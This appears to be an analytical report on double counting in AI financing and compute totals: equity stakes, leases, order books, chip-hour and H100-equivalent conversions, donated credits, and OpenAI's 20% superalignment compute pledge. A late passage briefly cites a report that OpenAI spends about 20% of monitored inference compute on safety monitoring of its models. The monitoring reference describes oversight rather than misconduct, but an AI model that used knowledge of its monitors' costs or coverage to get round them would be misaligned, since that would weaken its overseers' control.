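In its filing for the quarter to 26 July, Nvidia (2026) reports $3.3 billion of equity-method investments in companies that finance AI infrastructure. Nvidia could lose up to $4.7 billion on the special-purpose companies among them, but it concluded that it was not the primary beneficiary of any. Its capital spending and debt therefore exclude whatever those companies build or borrow.

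### xAI inside SpaceX

Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX merged with the AI developer xAI in February 2026. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) puts the group's 2025 revenue at $18.67 billion. The investor Tunguz divides this into $11.4 billion from the satellite internet service Starlink, $4.1 billion from the space business and $3.2 billion from AI, including the social network X. Adding a separate figure for xAI to the group's total would count xAI's revenue twice. Comparing the group's revenue with an older figure for SpaceX alone would overstate growth, because including the AI business raises the total by 21%.

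AI accounts for much more of the group's capital spending. The group spent $12.7 billion on AI in 2025, out of a total that Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing* puts at $20.73 billion. A list of AI investment should count only the $12.7 billion, since the rest went into rockets and satellites.

Much of xAI's revenue came from Musk's other businesses, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026). After the merger, any sales to SpaceX are internal and drop out of the group's revenue. Sales to Tesla still count because Tesla was outside the group when SpaceX filed.

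Anthropic is also outside the group, so the $1.25 billion a month it agreed to pay SpaceX for compute counts as revenue. But the payments are rent for chips that SpaceX has already recorded as capital spending. Adding a year of rent, $15 billion, to the $12.7 billion of capital spending would count some of the same machines twice, once when SpaceX bought them and again when Anthropic used them.

### Hyperion: in two announcements and neither company's capital spending

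Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana belongs to a joint venture owned 80% by funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital and 20% by Meta, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta, Blue Owl Confirm JV for Hyperion Data Center* (2025). The partners agreed to pay their shares of about $27 billion in development costs, or about $21.6 billion for the funds and $5.4 billion for Meta. If both announce the same $27 billion project, adding the announcements gives $54 billion.

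Adding up capital spending could miss the project altogether. Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) explains that the venture builds and owns the campus while its debt stays off Meta's books. Meta doesn't consolidate the venture, so Meta's capital spending excludes the construction costs. Those costs are also unlikely to appear as Blue Owl's capital spending, because investment funds generally report the value of their holdings instead of the buildings those holdings own. An analyst therefore needs a separate row for the venture.

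Bloomberg also reported $26 billion of debt funding and a $30 billion "private capital deal". These figures are money raised for the project, so adding them to the $27 billion would count the same buildings again. The development cost covers buildings, power, cooling and network connections. Any chips that Meta buys for the campus would be additional and appear in its own capital spending.

Whether Meta should consolidate the venture depends on more than its 20% stake. Meta manages the construction, will rent the entire campus, and has promised the venture a capped payment if it leaves within the first 16 years and the campus is worth too little. These facts favour consolidation, while the cap, the initial lease of only four years and Blue Owl's majority stake count against it. Meta's auditor, EY, wrote a note about the arrangement. Auditors use such notes to identify difficult judgements,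 so the note doesn't mean that EY disagrees with Meta, although GMT8 Press' *Meta spun off a $27 billion data center project* (2026) describes it as a warning.

### One data centre, several leases

Leases cause double counting between unrelated companies too. Suppose a small cloud company spends 30 on a building and 70 on chips, then rents everything to a large cloud company for 32 a year over five years, a total lease commitment of 160. Adding the small company's capital spending to that commitment gives 260, which counts the building and chips twice, because 100 of the rent repays their cost. The other 60 covers electricity, staff, interest and profit. The right total is 100 for the building and chips, or 160 for what the large company will pay.

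The small cloud company could instead rent the building from a property developer for 45 over the five years. The developer would then report 30 of capital spending, the small cloud company 70 of capital spending and 45 of lease commitments, and the large one 160. These figures add up to 305 for the same building and chips.

Adding up only capital spending doesn't always prevent double counting. Some companies include finance leases, which are close to purchases on credit, in the capital spending they announce, so the owner and the tenant may both report the same equipment.

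Fortune (2026) cites an estimate by the rating agency Moody's that the largest cloud companies had signed $662 billion of data-centre leases that had not yet begun. Companies don't put a lease on the balance sheet until it begins. Adding these leases to the same companies' capital spending would combine many years of rent with one year of purchases. It would count a building twice only if the total also included the landlords' spending.

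Leases can also move between companies. In July 2026, Nvidia had $20 billion of future data-centre leases that it expected to reassign to other companies. Once it does, the new tenants will report those commitments, and adding their figures to Nvidia's July figure will count the leases twice.

Guarantees can also lead to double counting. SB Energy is developing a campus in Ohio where OpenAI will rent data centres for 20 years. Nvidia guarantees part of the rent and power payments, up to $105 billion, and the site will almost exclusively use Nvidia's hardware. The guarantee begins to take effect when the first building opens, which Nvidia expects in the year to January 2029, and shrinks as OpenAI pays. ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026) reports that Nvidia had paid nothing under any of its guarantees by November. If OpenAI defaults,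 Nvidia will pay bills that OpenAI already owed, so the $105 billion should never be added to OpenAI's commitments for the site.

### From Nvidia to Anthropic and back

An investment can return to the investor as a sale. In November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of capacity on Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to Világgazdaság's *Egymásnak adják a milliárdokat az AI-óriások* (2026). Microsoft buys chips from Nvidia to provide that capacity. In a results announcement, Nvidia mentions its investment together with Anthropic's expansion on Azure.

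Suppose Nvidia invests 10, Anthropic spends all of it on Azure, and Microsoft uses 6 of that to buy chips:

| Transaction | Amount | In the payer's accounts | In the recipient's accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia buys shares in Anthropic | 10 | Investment, an asset | Equity finance, which is not revenue |
| Anthropic rents capacity from Microsoft | 10 | Operating cost | Revenue |
| Microsoft buys chips from Nvidia | 6 | Capital spending | Revenue |

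The transactions add up to 26, although the only new money was Nvidia's 10. Each kind of figure needs its own total:

| Figure | Can be added to | Double counts if added to |
|---|---|---|
| Equity finance | Other companies' equity finance, minus what they invested in one another | The spending it pays for |
| Capital spending | Other companies' capital spending, if each asset has one owner on the list | Rent for the same assets, or the owner's depreciation |
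| Operating cost | Other companies' operating costs, minus purchases from one another | The supplier's revenue |
| Revenue | Other companies' revenue, minus purchases from one another | The customer's costs or capital spending |

The value of a stake can rise without any new investment. Microsoft valued its 27% of OpenAI at about $135 billion in October 2025, but it had not just paid that amount. Nvidia's holdings in private companies grew from $22.3 billion to $47.9 billion in the first half of its 2027 financial year. Nvidia recorded $31.0 billion of net purchases and $7.4 billion of net gains, and moved $12.7 billion to other categories, mainly because companies had gone public. Adding January's private holdings to July's public ones would count some of the same shares twice.

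Announced investments may also never happen in full. Nvidia's plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI was a letter of intent, and Flash.gr's *Keiretsu* notes that later reports described a new investment of $30 billion. Alberto's *How the AI Industry Runs on Its Own Money* treats the $100 billion as already invested. Adding both figures would give $130 billion, more than four times the later investment.

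Similar confusion may explain a very high estimate of Nvidia's support for its customers. Foroohar, in *This is the problem with the circular AI economy*, puts its vendor financing, or help for customers buying its products, at just under $700 billion. Nvidia's July filing lists $99 billion of stakes in other companies, $25 billion of promised investments, $36 billion of agreements to rent capacity from AI clouds, $20 billion of leases to reassign and $108.5 billion of guarantees, including the one for Ohio. These total $289 billion, even counting the many promised payments that may never be needed. The higher estimate may include Nvidia's orders from its own suppliers, or the more than $500 billion that it hopes outside lenders will provide, neither of which is money Nvidia has given or lent to customers.

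### Whether the demand is real

Removing double counting doesn't show whether anyone outside the loop wants the product. If Nvidia, Anthropic and Microsoft were one group, the investment, the rent and the chip sale would disappear from its accounts. At Nvidia's gross margin of 75%, the group would record the chips at their manufacturing cost of 1.5 instead of their sale price of 6, and Nvidia's gross profit of 4.5 would disappear. The group's revenue would be only what outside customers paid.

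If those payments fall short, a supplier that owns shares in its customer loses both sales and the value of those shares. Mint's *Is the flurry of circular AI deals a win-win* compares this with Lucent, a telecoms equipment maker that lent customers billions to buy its products in the 1990s and wrote off the loans when those customers failed. Unlike a lender, Nvidia as a shareholder profits if the customer succeeds but has no right to repayment.

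In October 2026, economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, measured such links among 1,246 AI companies. Boursorama's *L'IA se finance à 55% en circuit fermé* reports that 55.2% of the money these companies received between 2021 and 2025 came from other AI companies. Deals in which an investor also traded with the recipient made up 16.1% of the deals between AI companies but 46.4% of their value. The 46.4% is not the share of money that returned to investors as sales, because the economists counted a whole funding round if any investor had traded with the recipient. A supplier that contributed $5 million to a $100 million round would add $100 million to the total.

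According to Nvidia's accounts, its net purchases of private holdings were $31.0 billion, equal to 17% of its $177.8 billion revenue in the same half-year. Even if every dollar had quickly come back as chip orders, the other 83% of revenue would still have come from elsewhere. This gives some support to a company memo that Jacobs quotes in *Nvidia's $4 trillion rise raises questions about financing its own customers*, which denied that Nvidia relied on vendor financing to increase revenue. But the share of revenue that depends on Nvidia's support could exceed 17%, because Nvidia also buys shares in listed companies and guarantees customers' obligations, and either kind of support may help a customer borrow far more than Nvidia contributes.

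Defenders of these deals argue that the deals solve a timing problem. Alberto quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describing one company with capital and chips to sell and another that was confident of future revenue. The BIS economists accept part of this argument. A supplier can see how fast its customer uses chips or computing capacity, so it may judge the customer's prospects better than a bank could. A customer may also invest in a supplier to secure scarce parts.

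In another defence, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, argued that demand increasingly comes from beyond the largest cloud companies (Fortune, 2026). In the quarter to October, those companies bought $60.1 billion of data-centre products and everyone else bought $47.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). But Nvidia said in its July filing that some of the growth in sales to everyone else came from large cloud companies renting from smaller ones, so demand is less diverse than the list of buyers suggests.

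The risks are also hard to measure. Quartz (2026) reports a BIS warning that companies may pledge the same asset as security to several lenders, which would count it more than once. In April 2026, the IMF judged that the effect of circular financing on financial stability "appears modest currently".

### Commitments, order books and later spending

When a customer signs a long contract, its supplier adds the amount to an order book, or backlog. OpenAI agreed to buy $300 billion of computing capacity from Oracle over about five years. If the spending were even, Oracle's accounts would show:

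| $ billion | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order book at the start | 300 | 240 | 180 | 120 | 60 |
| Revenue during the year | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Order book at the end | 240 | 180 | 120 | 60 | 0 |

OpenAI's $300 billion commitment is the same money as Oracle's original order book. Adding that order book to five years of revenue counts the same money twice and gives $600 billion, and adding the order books at the start of each year gives $900 billion. Oracle's spending on chips for the contract also overlaps with OpenAI's commitment, since OpenAI's payments have to cover that cost.

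Alberto counts $688 billion of cloud commitments by OpenAI and $330 billion by Anthropic, which together make up about half of the combined order books of Microsoft, Oracle, Google and Amazon. Adding the developers' commitments to those order books would count about $1 trillion twice, raising the total from roughly $2 trillion to $3 trillion. These amounts are rough because they come from announcements that cover different periods.

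Contract extensions can also lead to double counting. In February 2026, OpenAI extended a $38 billion contract with Amazon by $100 billion, bringing the total to $138 billion. A list that included both the original contract and the new total would show $176 billion. In the same deal, Amazon announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI, but only $15 billion was due at first and the rest depended on conditions.

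Some commitments to pay for computing capacity shrink if another customer takes it. Nvidia's $36 billion of agreements with AI clouds let the clouds sell the capacity to someone else at a better price. If a start-up rents it, Nvidia's commitment falls, so adding the start-up's contract to Nvidia's earlier figure counts the same capacity twice.

Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers reached $390 billion in October 2026, mainly because it had ordered several years of memory. The same memory could appear in a manufacturer's order book, Nvidia's commitments, Nvidia's revenue when it sells the finished product, and a cloud company's capital spending.

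Customers can sometimes cancel compute contracts early. The Innovation Attorney reports that Anthropic's contract with SpaceX runs to May 2029, so it would be worth about $45 billion over three years. But the marketing firm Digital Applied (2026) reports that either side can end it with 90 days' notice. If that is right, only about $3.75 billion is firm, and the other $41 billion belongs in a forecast rather than a total of binding commitments.

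## How compute differs from money in accounting

When a customer cancels a compute contract, the chips stay where they are and another customer can rent them. But a foundation that has paid a grant no longer has the money, so double counting of money mostly affects flows. Compute is often counted twice in stocks as well, because the owner still has the chips while a customer runs work on them.

| Property | Money | Compute | Consequence for a total |
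|---|---|---|---|
| Passing it on | The payer gives it up | The owner keeps the chip and rents out its time | Several organisations can list one chip on the same day |
| Storage | An unspent dollar is still there next year | Nobody can save an unused chip-hour | Each chip-hour belongs to one year only |
| Ageing | Inflation slowly reduces its value | Rents fall as faster chips arrive, and chips eventually fail | Spending can fall while capacity stays the same |
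| Interchangeability | Any dollar will do | Chips differ in speed, memory and connections | Adding different chips requires a conversion |

A chip-hour is the use of one chip for one hour. If 10,000 chips stand idle for a day, their owner loses 240,000 chip-hours and can't recover them by running the chips for longer the next day. A regranting fund can keep unspent money for the next year, but chip-hours have no balance to carry forward, so for any year:

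chip-hours available = chip-hours the owner uses + chip-hours renters use + idle chip-hours

If users report more chip-hours in total than the chips could supply, somebody has counted the same hours twice. Prepaid contracts and credits carry over, but they are claims on chip-hours that the supplier still has to provide.

### Finding the same chips in two lists

A chip can be identified individually, unlike a dollar in a pooled fund. It has a serial number, sits in one building, and draws power from one connection. Companies don't normally publish serial numbers, so outsiders have to rely on location and power data. If a cloud company and a developer both list 10,000 chips at the same address, an analyst can tell that they are probably counting the same chips, even without a record of payments between them.

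A site's power supply limits how many chips it can run. Epoch AI estimates that an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, needs about 1,453 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment. A site with 15 megawatts for such equipment can run about 10,300 of them. If an owner and a renter each report 10,000 H100s there, 20,000 chips would need 29 megawatts, so nearly all of the chips must have been counted twice. This test works only if both companies say where their chips are.

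Double counting is also harder to notice with compute because several companies can truthfully say they "have" the same chips. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft obtains some capacity from smaller cloud companies and rents it to its own customers. Suppose a small cloud company owns 10,000 chips, Microsoft rents them all, and a developer rents them from Microsoft. If each company reports having 10,000 chips, adding their reports gives 30,000. The cloud company means that it owns the chips, Microsoft that it has them under contract, and the developer that it is using them. A total needs to use only one of these meanings.

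Users can also take turns on the same chips. If 40 research groups share a cluster of 1,000 chips, each can report access to 1,000 chips, and the total comes to 40,000. Counting the chip-hours each group uses avoids this overcount, as long as the cluster assigns each chip to one group at a time.

### Converting between units

Analysts usually express different chips as H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same peak speed. One operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, is a FLOP, and FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. Here are the main units for a cluster of 10,000 H100s:

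| Unit | Stock or flow | 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| H100e | Stock | 10,000 |
| Peak speed | Stock | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s |
| IT power, the most that the computing equipment draws | Stock | 14.5 megawatts |
| Chip-hours | Flow | 87.6 million a year |
| Operations at full use | Flow | 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year |
| Operations at 40% of full use | Flow | 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year |
| Rent at $2 per chip-hour | Flow | $175 million a year |

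The calculation starts from the H100's peak of 1,979 teraFLOP/s, or 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second:

1. Multiplying by 10,000 chips gives about 2.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.
2. A year has 8,760 hours, so the chips supply 87.6 million chip-hours.
3. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so they could perform 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP at full speed.
4. Real programs run below the peak because chips wait for data from memory and from one another. At 40%, the year's work is 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.
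5. At $2 an hour, 87.6 million chip-hours cost $175 million.

The 40% has to cover idle time as well as running below peak speed. If the chips are busy for 80% of the year and reach 40% of peak speed while busy, they do 32% of the possible work, or 2.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. *FAIR-Compute* (2026), a study of shared research computing in the UK, reports that the gap between occupancy and productive use came up repeatedly in interviews with operators and officials at seven organisations. A cluster's records may show that a job occupied a chip for ten hours even if the chip was waiting for most of that time.

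Analysts often have to work backwards from spending. The formula is:

H100e = annual rent ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760)

For the end of 2024, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic was spending $3.58 billion a year on compute at about $1.95 per H100e-hour, which gives 209,000 H100e. At the ends of Epoch AI's price range, $1.51 and $2.52, the same spending would give 271,000 and 162,000 H100e. Rents also change over time. One-year rentals of H100s fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 during 2024. The 10,000 chips in the example would cost $263 million a year at $3 an hour and a third less at $2, for the same capacity.

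Power is sometimes a better starting point, but the same cluster can have several power figures. Ten thousand H100s draw about 7 megawatts at Nvidia's rating of 700 watts per chip, or 14.5 megawatts with the rest of the IT equipment. Cooling and electrical losses raise the site's total to between 16 and 25 megawatts, using Epoch AI's range of 1.1 to 1.7 for the ratio of site power to IT power. An analyst who mistook the site's 25 megawatts for IT power would infer about 17,000 H100s instead of 10,000.

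Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's compute from both its power capacity and its cloud spending. For the end of 2025, the estimates were 1.74 million H100e from power and 1.64 million from spending. For the end of 2024, they were 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending, which is about a third more. Epoch AI prefers the power method because OpenAI disclosed its power capacity at both dates, whereas the spending method requires inferring a year-end rate from annual totals. Both methods measure the same fleet, so a table that listed the two estimates in separate rows and added them would count the fleet twice.

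### What equal peak speed leaves out

The conversion from power to H100e depends on the type of chip, as these figures for 14.5 megawatts of IT power show:

| Chip | IT power per chip | H100e per chip | Number of chips | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,453 watts | 1.00 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 watts | 0.66 | 16,700 | 11,000 |
| Nvidia GB200, per processor | 2,090 watts | 2.53 | 7,000 | 17,600 |

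The Trainium2 site has by far the most chips and the GB200 site has the fewest, but the GB200 site ranks first when measured in H100e. H100e is more informative than a chip count, but it compares chips only by peak speed.

Counting chips in H100-equivalents (H100e) leaves out differences in memory. Epoch AI counts the H200 and the H100 as one H100e each because they have the same peak speed, but the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80. To produce text, a chip has to read a model's parameters from memory repeatedly, so the size and speed of its memory often matter more than its peak speed. A company that serves customers with H200s may need fewer chips than its H100e figure suggests.

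Networking matters most in training. Ten thousand H100s count as 10,000 H100e whether they are in one building or scattered across a hundred offices. But chips training one large model together must constantly exchange results, and the scattered chips would spend much of their time waiting for data.

Precision, the number of bits a chip uses to store each number, can change the conversion. The H100's 1,979 teraFLOP/s is for 8-bit numbers, and its 16-bit speed is about half that. At 40% of peak, the 10,000 H100s would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year if they did only 16-bit work, instead of 2.5 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI uses the 16-bit speed of chips that can't do 8-bit work, so a chip that matches the H100 at 16 bits but lacks an 8-bit mode counts as only half an H100e. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high for "sparse" calculations, which skip some of the zeros. A total that mixes sparse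 and ordinary figures counts some chips at twice their ordinary capacity, even if it includes each chip only once.

The number of H100s equivalent to a given computing capacity depends on the numerical precision at which the chip's speed is measured. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, a US programme that gives researchers access to computing. Its report *The NAIRR Pilot* put the capacity of a group of computers at 3.77 exaFLOPS (3.77 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s) and converted this to roughly 5,000 H100s. That implies about 750 teraFLOP/s per H100, close to the 16-bit speed of a slower version of the chip. Dividing by the 8-bit speed of 1,979 teraFLOP/s would give about 1,900 H100s. The larger number is probably the better comparison, because many of the machines are too old to have been rated at 8 bits, but it can't be added to Epoch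 AI's 8-bit totals.

The group contained about 29,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common type of AI chip, along with 27,500 ordinary processors and six specialised systems. Researchers also use these machines for simulations and other work, so even a correct conversion would overstate the capacity available for AI.

### Purchase price, rent and depreciation

An owner pays for chips once, but their cost can appear again each year in the owner's accounts as depreciation and in its customers' accounts as rent. The OECD's rules for research infrastructure deal with this by counting the purchase when it happens. Governments add the cost of running the equipment, minus any user fees, and leave out depreciation and financing costs. Researchers who pay to use the equipment count their fees as a current cost.

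Suppose a government agency buys 10,000 chips for $300 million and uses them for four years. Running them costs $40 million a year, and researchers pay $25 million of that in fees.

| $ million | Year 1 | Each of years 2–4 | Four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Running costs that fees don't cover | 15 | 15 | 60 |
| Fees, in the researchers' accounts | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| Correct total | 340 | 40 | 460 |
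| Depreciation | 75 | 75 | 300 |
| Running costs that fees do cover | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| Sum of all the entries | 440 | 140 | 860 |

The correct total is $460 million, which is the purchase price plus four years of running costs. Adding depreciation counts the purchase twice, and adding the agency's full running costs counts the researchers' fees twice.

The rule is easy to misapply when fees also cover depreciation, which the OECD says they sometimes do. If researchers pay $115 million a year, to cover $40 million of running costs and $75 million of depreciation, their fees over the four years total $460 million, which is already the full cost. The agency's running costs minus fees are −$75 million a year, or −$300 million over the four years. Entering this negative figure gives the right total because it cancels the purchase. A compiler who assumes that a cost can't be negative will enter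 zero instead, and the total will rise to $760 million.

The OECD's guidance for organisations that do research has a similar weakness. Under it, survey respondents who own a facility should leave out running costs that they recover from users, but still count the full cost of the purchase. If the fees users pay include depreciation, part of the purchase cost will therefore be counted twice unless the statistician makes a further adjustment.

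When a research group rents from a commercial cloud company outside the perimeter, only the rent counts. This prevents double counting but makes years hard to compare. A laboratory that bought the 10,000 chips would report $300 million in the first year and only running costs afterwards, while one that rented them at $2 an hour would report $175 million every year. Both laboratories would have the same capacity in chip-hours in all four years. The OECD warns that large, irregular purchases can distort comparisons.

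### Grants made in computing time

Some researchers use research facilities free of charge. The OECD allows statisticians to estimate a market value for these facilities, but warns them not to count the cost for both the supplier and the recipient. Donated compute can be counted twice in the same way, and donors describe it in different units.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched the NAIRR pilot in January 2024 with other agencies and private partners. Microsoft offered $20 million in credits for its Azure cloud. NVIDIA's *US National Science Foundation Launches National AI Research Resource Pilot* puts the chip maker's commitment at $30 million in technology over two years, of which $24 million was computing, according to FedScoop's *NSF launches NAIRR pilot*. The cloud company Voltage Park later promised one million H100 GPU-hours, according to the NSF. *Getting Access to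 NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) also lists training data and AI tokens, the pieces of text by which companies charge for model use.

The dollar value of such gifts depends on the price assigned to each GPU-hour. FedTech (2024) described Nvidia's first offering as about 1,000 node-months, where a node-month is the use of one server for one month. At eight GPUs per server and 730 hours per month, this is about 5.84 million GPU-hours. If the whole $24 million was for this time, Nvidia valued it at about $4.11 per GPU-hour.

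At that price, Voltage Park's million hours would be worth $4.1 million, and at $2 an hour, $2 million. If the chips would otherwise have stood idle, the donor's extra cost might be little more than electricity, or about $150,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the donor turned away a paying customer, the cost was the lost rent. The recipient's benefit is a separate amount that can't exceed the price of a suitable alternative.

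None of these values is wrong, but donors have a reason to announce the highest. For example, Nvidia's five-year promise of compute for UK research, at $50 million a year, would cover about 2,900 H100s running all year at $2 per chip-hour, but only about 1,400 at $4.11. Publishing the chip-hours, as Voltage Park did, lets readers apply their own price.

Credits can also go unused. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) lists the terms on which large companies give researchers access to compute. Amazon's research credits run in 12-month cycles, Google's expire at the end of each cycle, and Microsoft's last as long as the credit agreement. Suppose a company offers $20 million in credits, a programme awards $15 million of them, and researchers use $9 million before the rest expire. The research received $9 million of compute at list price, and the other $11 million of the offer can't be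 used next year unless the company renews it.

Adding up awards of computing time can also count the same hours twice. *FAIR-Compute* reports that DiRAC, a UK computing service for physicists, reviews allocations whose use falls below a threshold. If a facility awards one million hours to a team that uses 400,000, and then gives the other 600,000 to a second team, its awards total 1.6 million hours even though its chips supplied only one million.

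Later announcements may divide up an earlier gift. AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions* invites applications for up to $3.5 million in Azure credits from Microsoft. If these credits come out of the original $20 million, adding the two figures counts up to $3.5 million twice. A cash grant for related work is easier to count. UC San Diego's *San Diego Supercomputer Center Receives NSF Grant to Enable AI Research* describes NSF money for technical support to research groups using Nvidia's donated cloud service. This money pays for staff, so it is additional to the $24 million.

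The most likely error in a funding total is to add a donor's credits to compute spending that already includes them. Suppose a research institute uses $5 million of donated credits and pays $3 million in cash for more compute. If it records the gift at market value, its accounts show $8 million of compute costs, and adding the donor's $5 million counts the gift twice, for a total of $13 million. If it records only the $3 million in cash, the analyst has to add the donor's $5 million, so the analyst needs to know which method the institute uses.

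If a foundation buys $5 million of credits from the cloud company and gives them to the institute, the same compute can appear as the foundation's grant, the cloud company's revenue and the institute's cost. Donated tokens can also lead to double counting, because the company that runs the model uses chip-hours to produce them. A total that already includes all of that company's chip-hours shouldn't add the compute behind its donated tokens.

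### OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent

In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), OpenAI pledged that over the next four years it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" to aligning AI systems much smarter than humans. Compute secured by a given date is a stock, but research uses compute as a flow, and the same chips supply more chip-hours the longer they run. The pledge gave a share and a period but didn't specify how much of the stock researchers could use each year.

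*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the promise confused people inside the company. A source said the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up to lead the work, never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the compute in the fourth.

OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The table below uses the 2023 figure as a stand-in for the compute secured by July of that year. The actual amount could have been lower, because OpenAI was growing, or higher, if "secured" included contracts for chips that had not yet arrived. A megawatt-year is one megawatt of capacity running for a year.

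| Reading of the pledge | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 stock in every year | 40 MW | 40 MW | 40 MW | 160 megawatt-years |
| 5% of the 2023 stock in every year | 10 MW | 10 MW | 10 MW | 40 megawatt-years |
| 2% a year for three years, then 14% | 4 MW | 4 MW | 4 MW | 40 megawatt-years |
| 20% of current capacity | 40 MW | 120 MW | 380 MW | Depends on growth |

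By the end of 2025, the most generous reading required 95 times as much compute as the least generous. OpenAI had grown so much by then that even the full 40 megawatts was only about 2% of its capacity.

Kahn's half-dozen sources agreed that the team never received close to 20% of the compute secured by July 2023. OpenAI reviewed compute budgets every quarter, and its leaders routinely rejected the team's requests for more between reviews. The company disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. This is strong evidence that OpenAI didn't give the team 20% from the start. It doesn't prove that the company broke the pledge as written, since the pledge's four years run until July 2027 and OpenAI said in the announcement that it expected other teams to contribute. But outsiders can't test the pledge until its last year, so it is of little use for estimating safety compute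 before then.

The wording of OpenAI's pledge changed as people repeated it. *Letter to OpenAI* (2024), from the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, asked whether the company would honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of "its computing resources" to safety research, which sounds like a share of everything OpenAI had. OpenAI's reply still referred to resources it "had secured", but BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) summarised the pledge as 20% of the company's computing resources. NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reproduces a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promising "at least 20% of the computing resources" to safety efforts across the whole company.

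Altman's wording changed both which work counts toward the pledge and which compute the 20% is taken from. The 2023 announcement was about superintelligence alignment, and it described the new team's work as additional to OpenAI's existing efforts on misuse, bias and other risks. Counting those efforts too makes the target easier to reach, but taking 20% of all current compute makes it harder. Anyone checking the pledge has to fix both definitions first, because otherwise the company could appear to meet or miss it without any change in how it uses its compute.

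The Next Web's 2026 report *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* gives a different 20% figure. It says OpenAI had begun monitoring its most capable models more closely, using compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, which is the compute used to run trained models. If the monitored work used a tenth of OpenAI's compute, the monitoring would use another 2%. OpenAI didn't disclose what share of its compute it monitors, so the new figure can't show whether the company has kept its 2023 promise, and the two percentages can't meaningfully be added.

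## Counting chips by sale, owner and user

Checking a pledge such as OpenAI's requires an estimate of the company's compute, and judging its place in the industry requires a total for the world. Epoch AI launched three datasets in 2026 that help with both by estimating how many AI chips vendors have sold, which companies own those chips, and how much capacity five leading developers use. All three express capacity in H100e. One chip can appear in all three, so adding figures from different datasets can count the same chip more than once.

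### Owners and users of the same chips

Suppose three cloud companies, A, B and N, own chips with capacities of 100, 60 and 20. A also rents all 20 of N's. Lab L uses 90 through A and 30 from B, and lab M uses 20 from B. A uses its remaining 30 itself, and B uses its remaining 10.

| Supplier | Lab L | Lab M | A itself | B itself | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (100 of its own, 20 rented from N) | 90 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 120 |
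| B | 30 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 60 |
| Sum | 120 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 180 |

The owners' capacities add up to 180 (100 + 60 + 20), and so do the users' (120 + 20 + 30 + 10). But if all five companies announce the capacity they can offer or use, the announcements add up to 340 (A 120, B 60, N 20, L 120 and M 20). The excess of 160 is the sum of the rentals: 20 from N to A, 90 from A to L, 30 from B to L and 20 from B to M. Subtracting the rentals gives 180, just as subtracting transfers corrects a total of grants.

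A list can include both labs and clouds if it counts only the capacity that the clouds use themselves. Adding the labs' 140 to the 40 that A and B use themselves gives the correct total of 180, whereas adding the labs' 140 to everything the clouds own gives 320. A wrong total also distorts shares. L uses two thirds of the capacity, but an analyst who divided its 120 by 340 would report 35%.

The table can't show who uses N's chips, because A has pooled them with its own. L might be using all 20 or none. As with a pooled grant fund, this makes the attribution uncertain but doesn't change the total.

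### Sales: dividing revenue by price

Chip vendors rarely publish how many chips they sell, so the estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* rest mostly on revenue. For Nvidia, the largest vendor, Epoch AI works in four steps:

1. Take Nvidia's quarterly revenue from computing products for data centres, without networking equipment and a small allowance for software and cloud services.
2. Divide it among chip models, using what Nvidia tells investors about their sales.
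3. Divide each model's revenue by its estimated average price.
4. Convert the chips into H100e.

Estimates of chip numbers based on revenue depend heavily on the assumed price. Epoch AI estimates that revenue from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, was about $126 billion up to October 2025. That implies 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or 5 million at $25,000. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave round figures of 4 million Hopper chips and $100 billion, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.5 million of the newer Blackwell chips. Huang's figure for Blackwell was 6 million, but he counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately, so using his figure as a chip count would count each of the 3 million chips twice.

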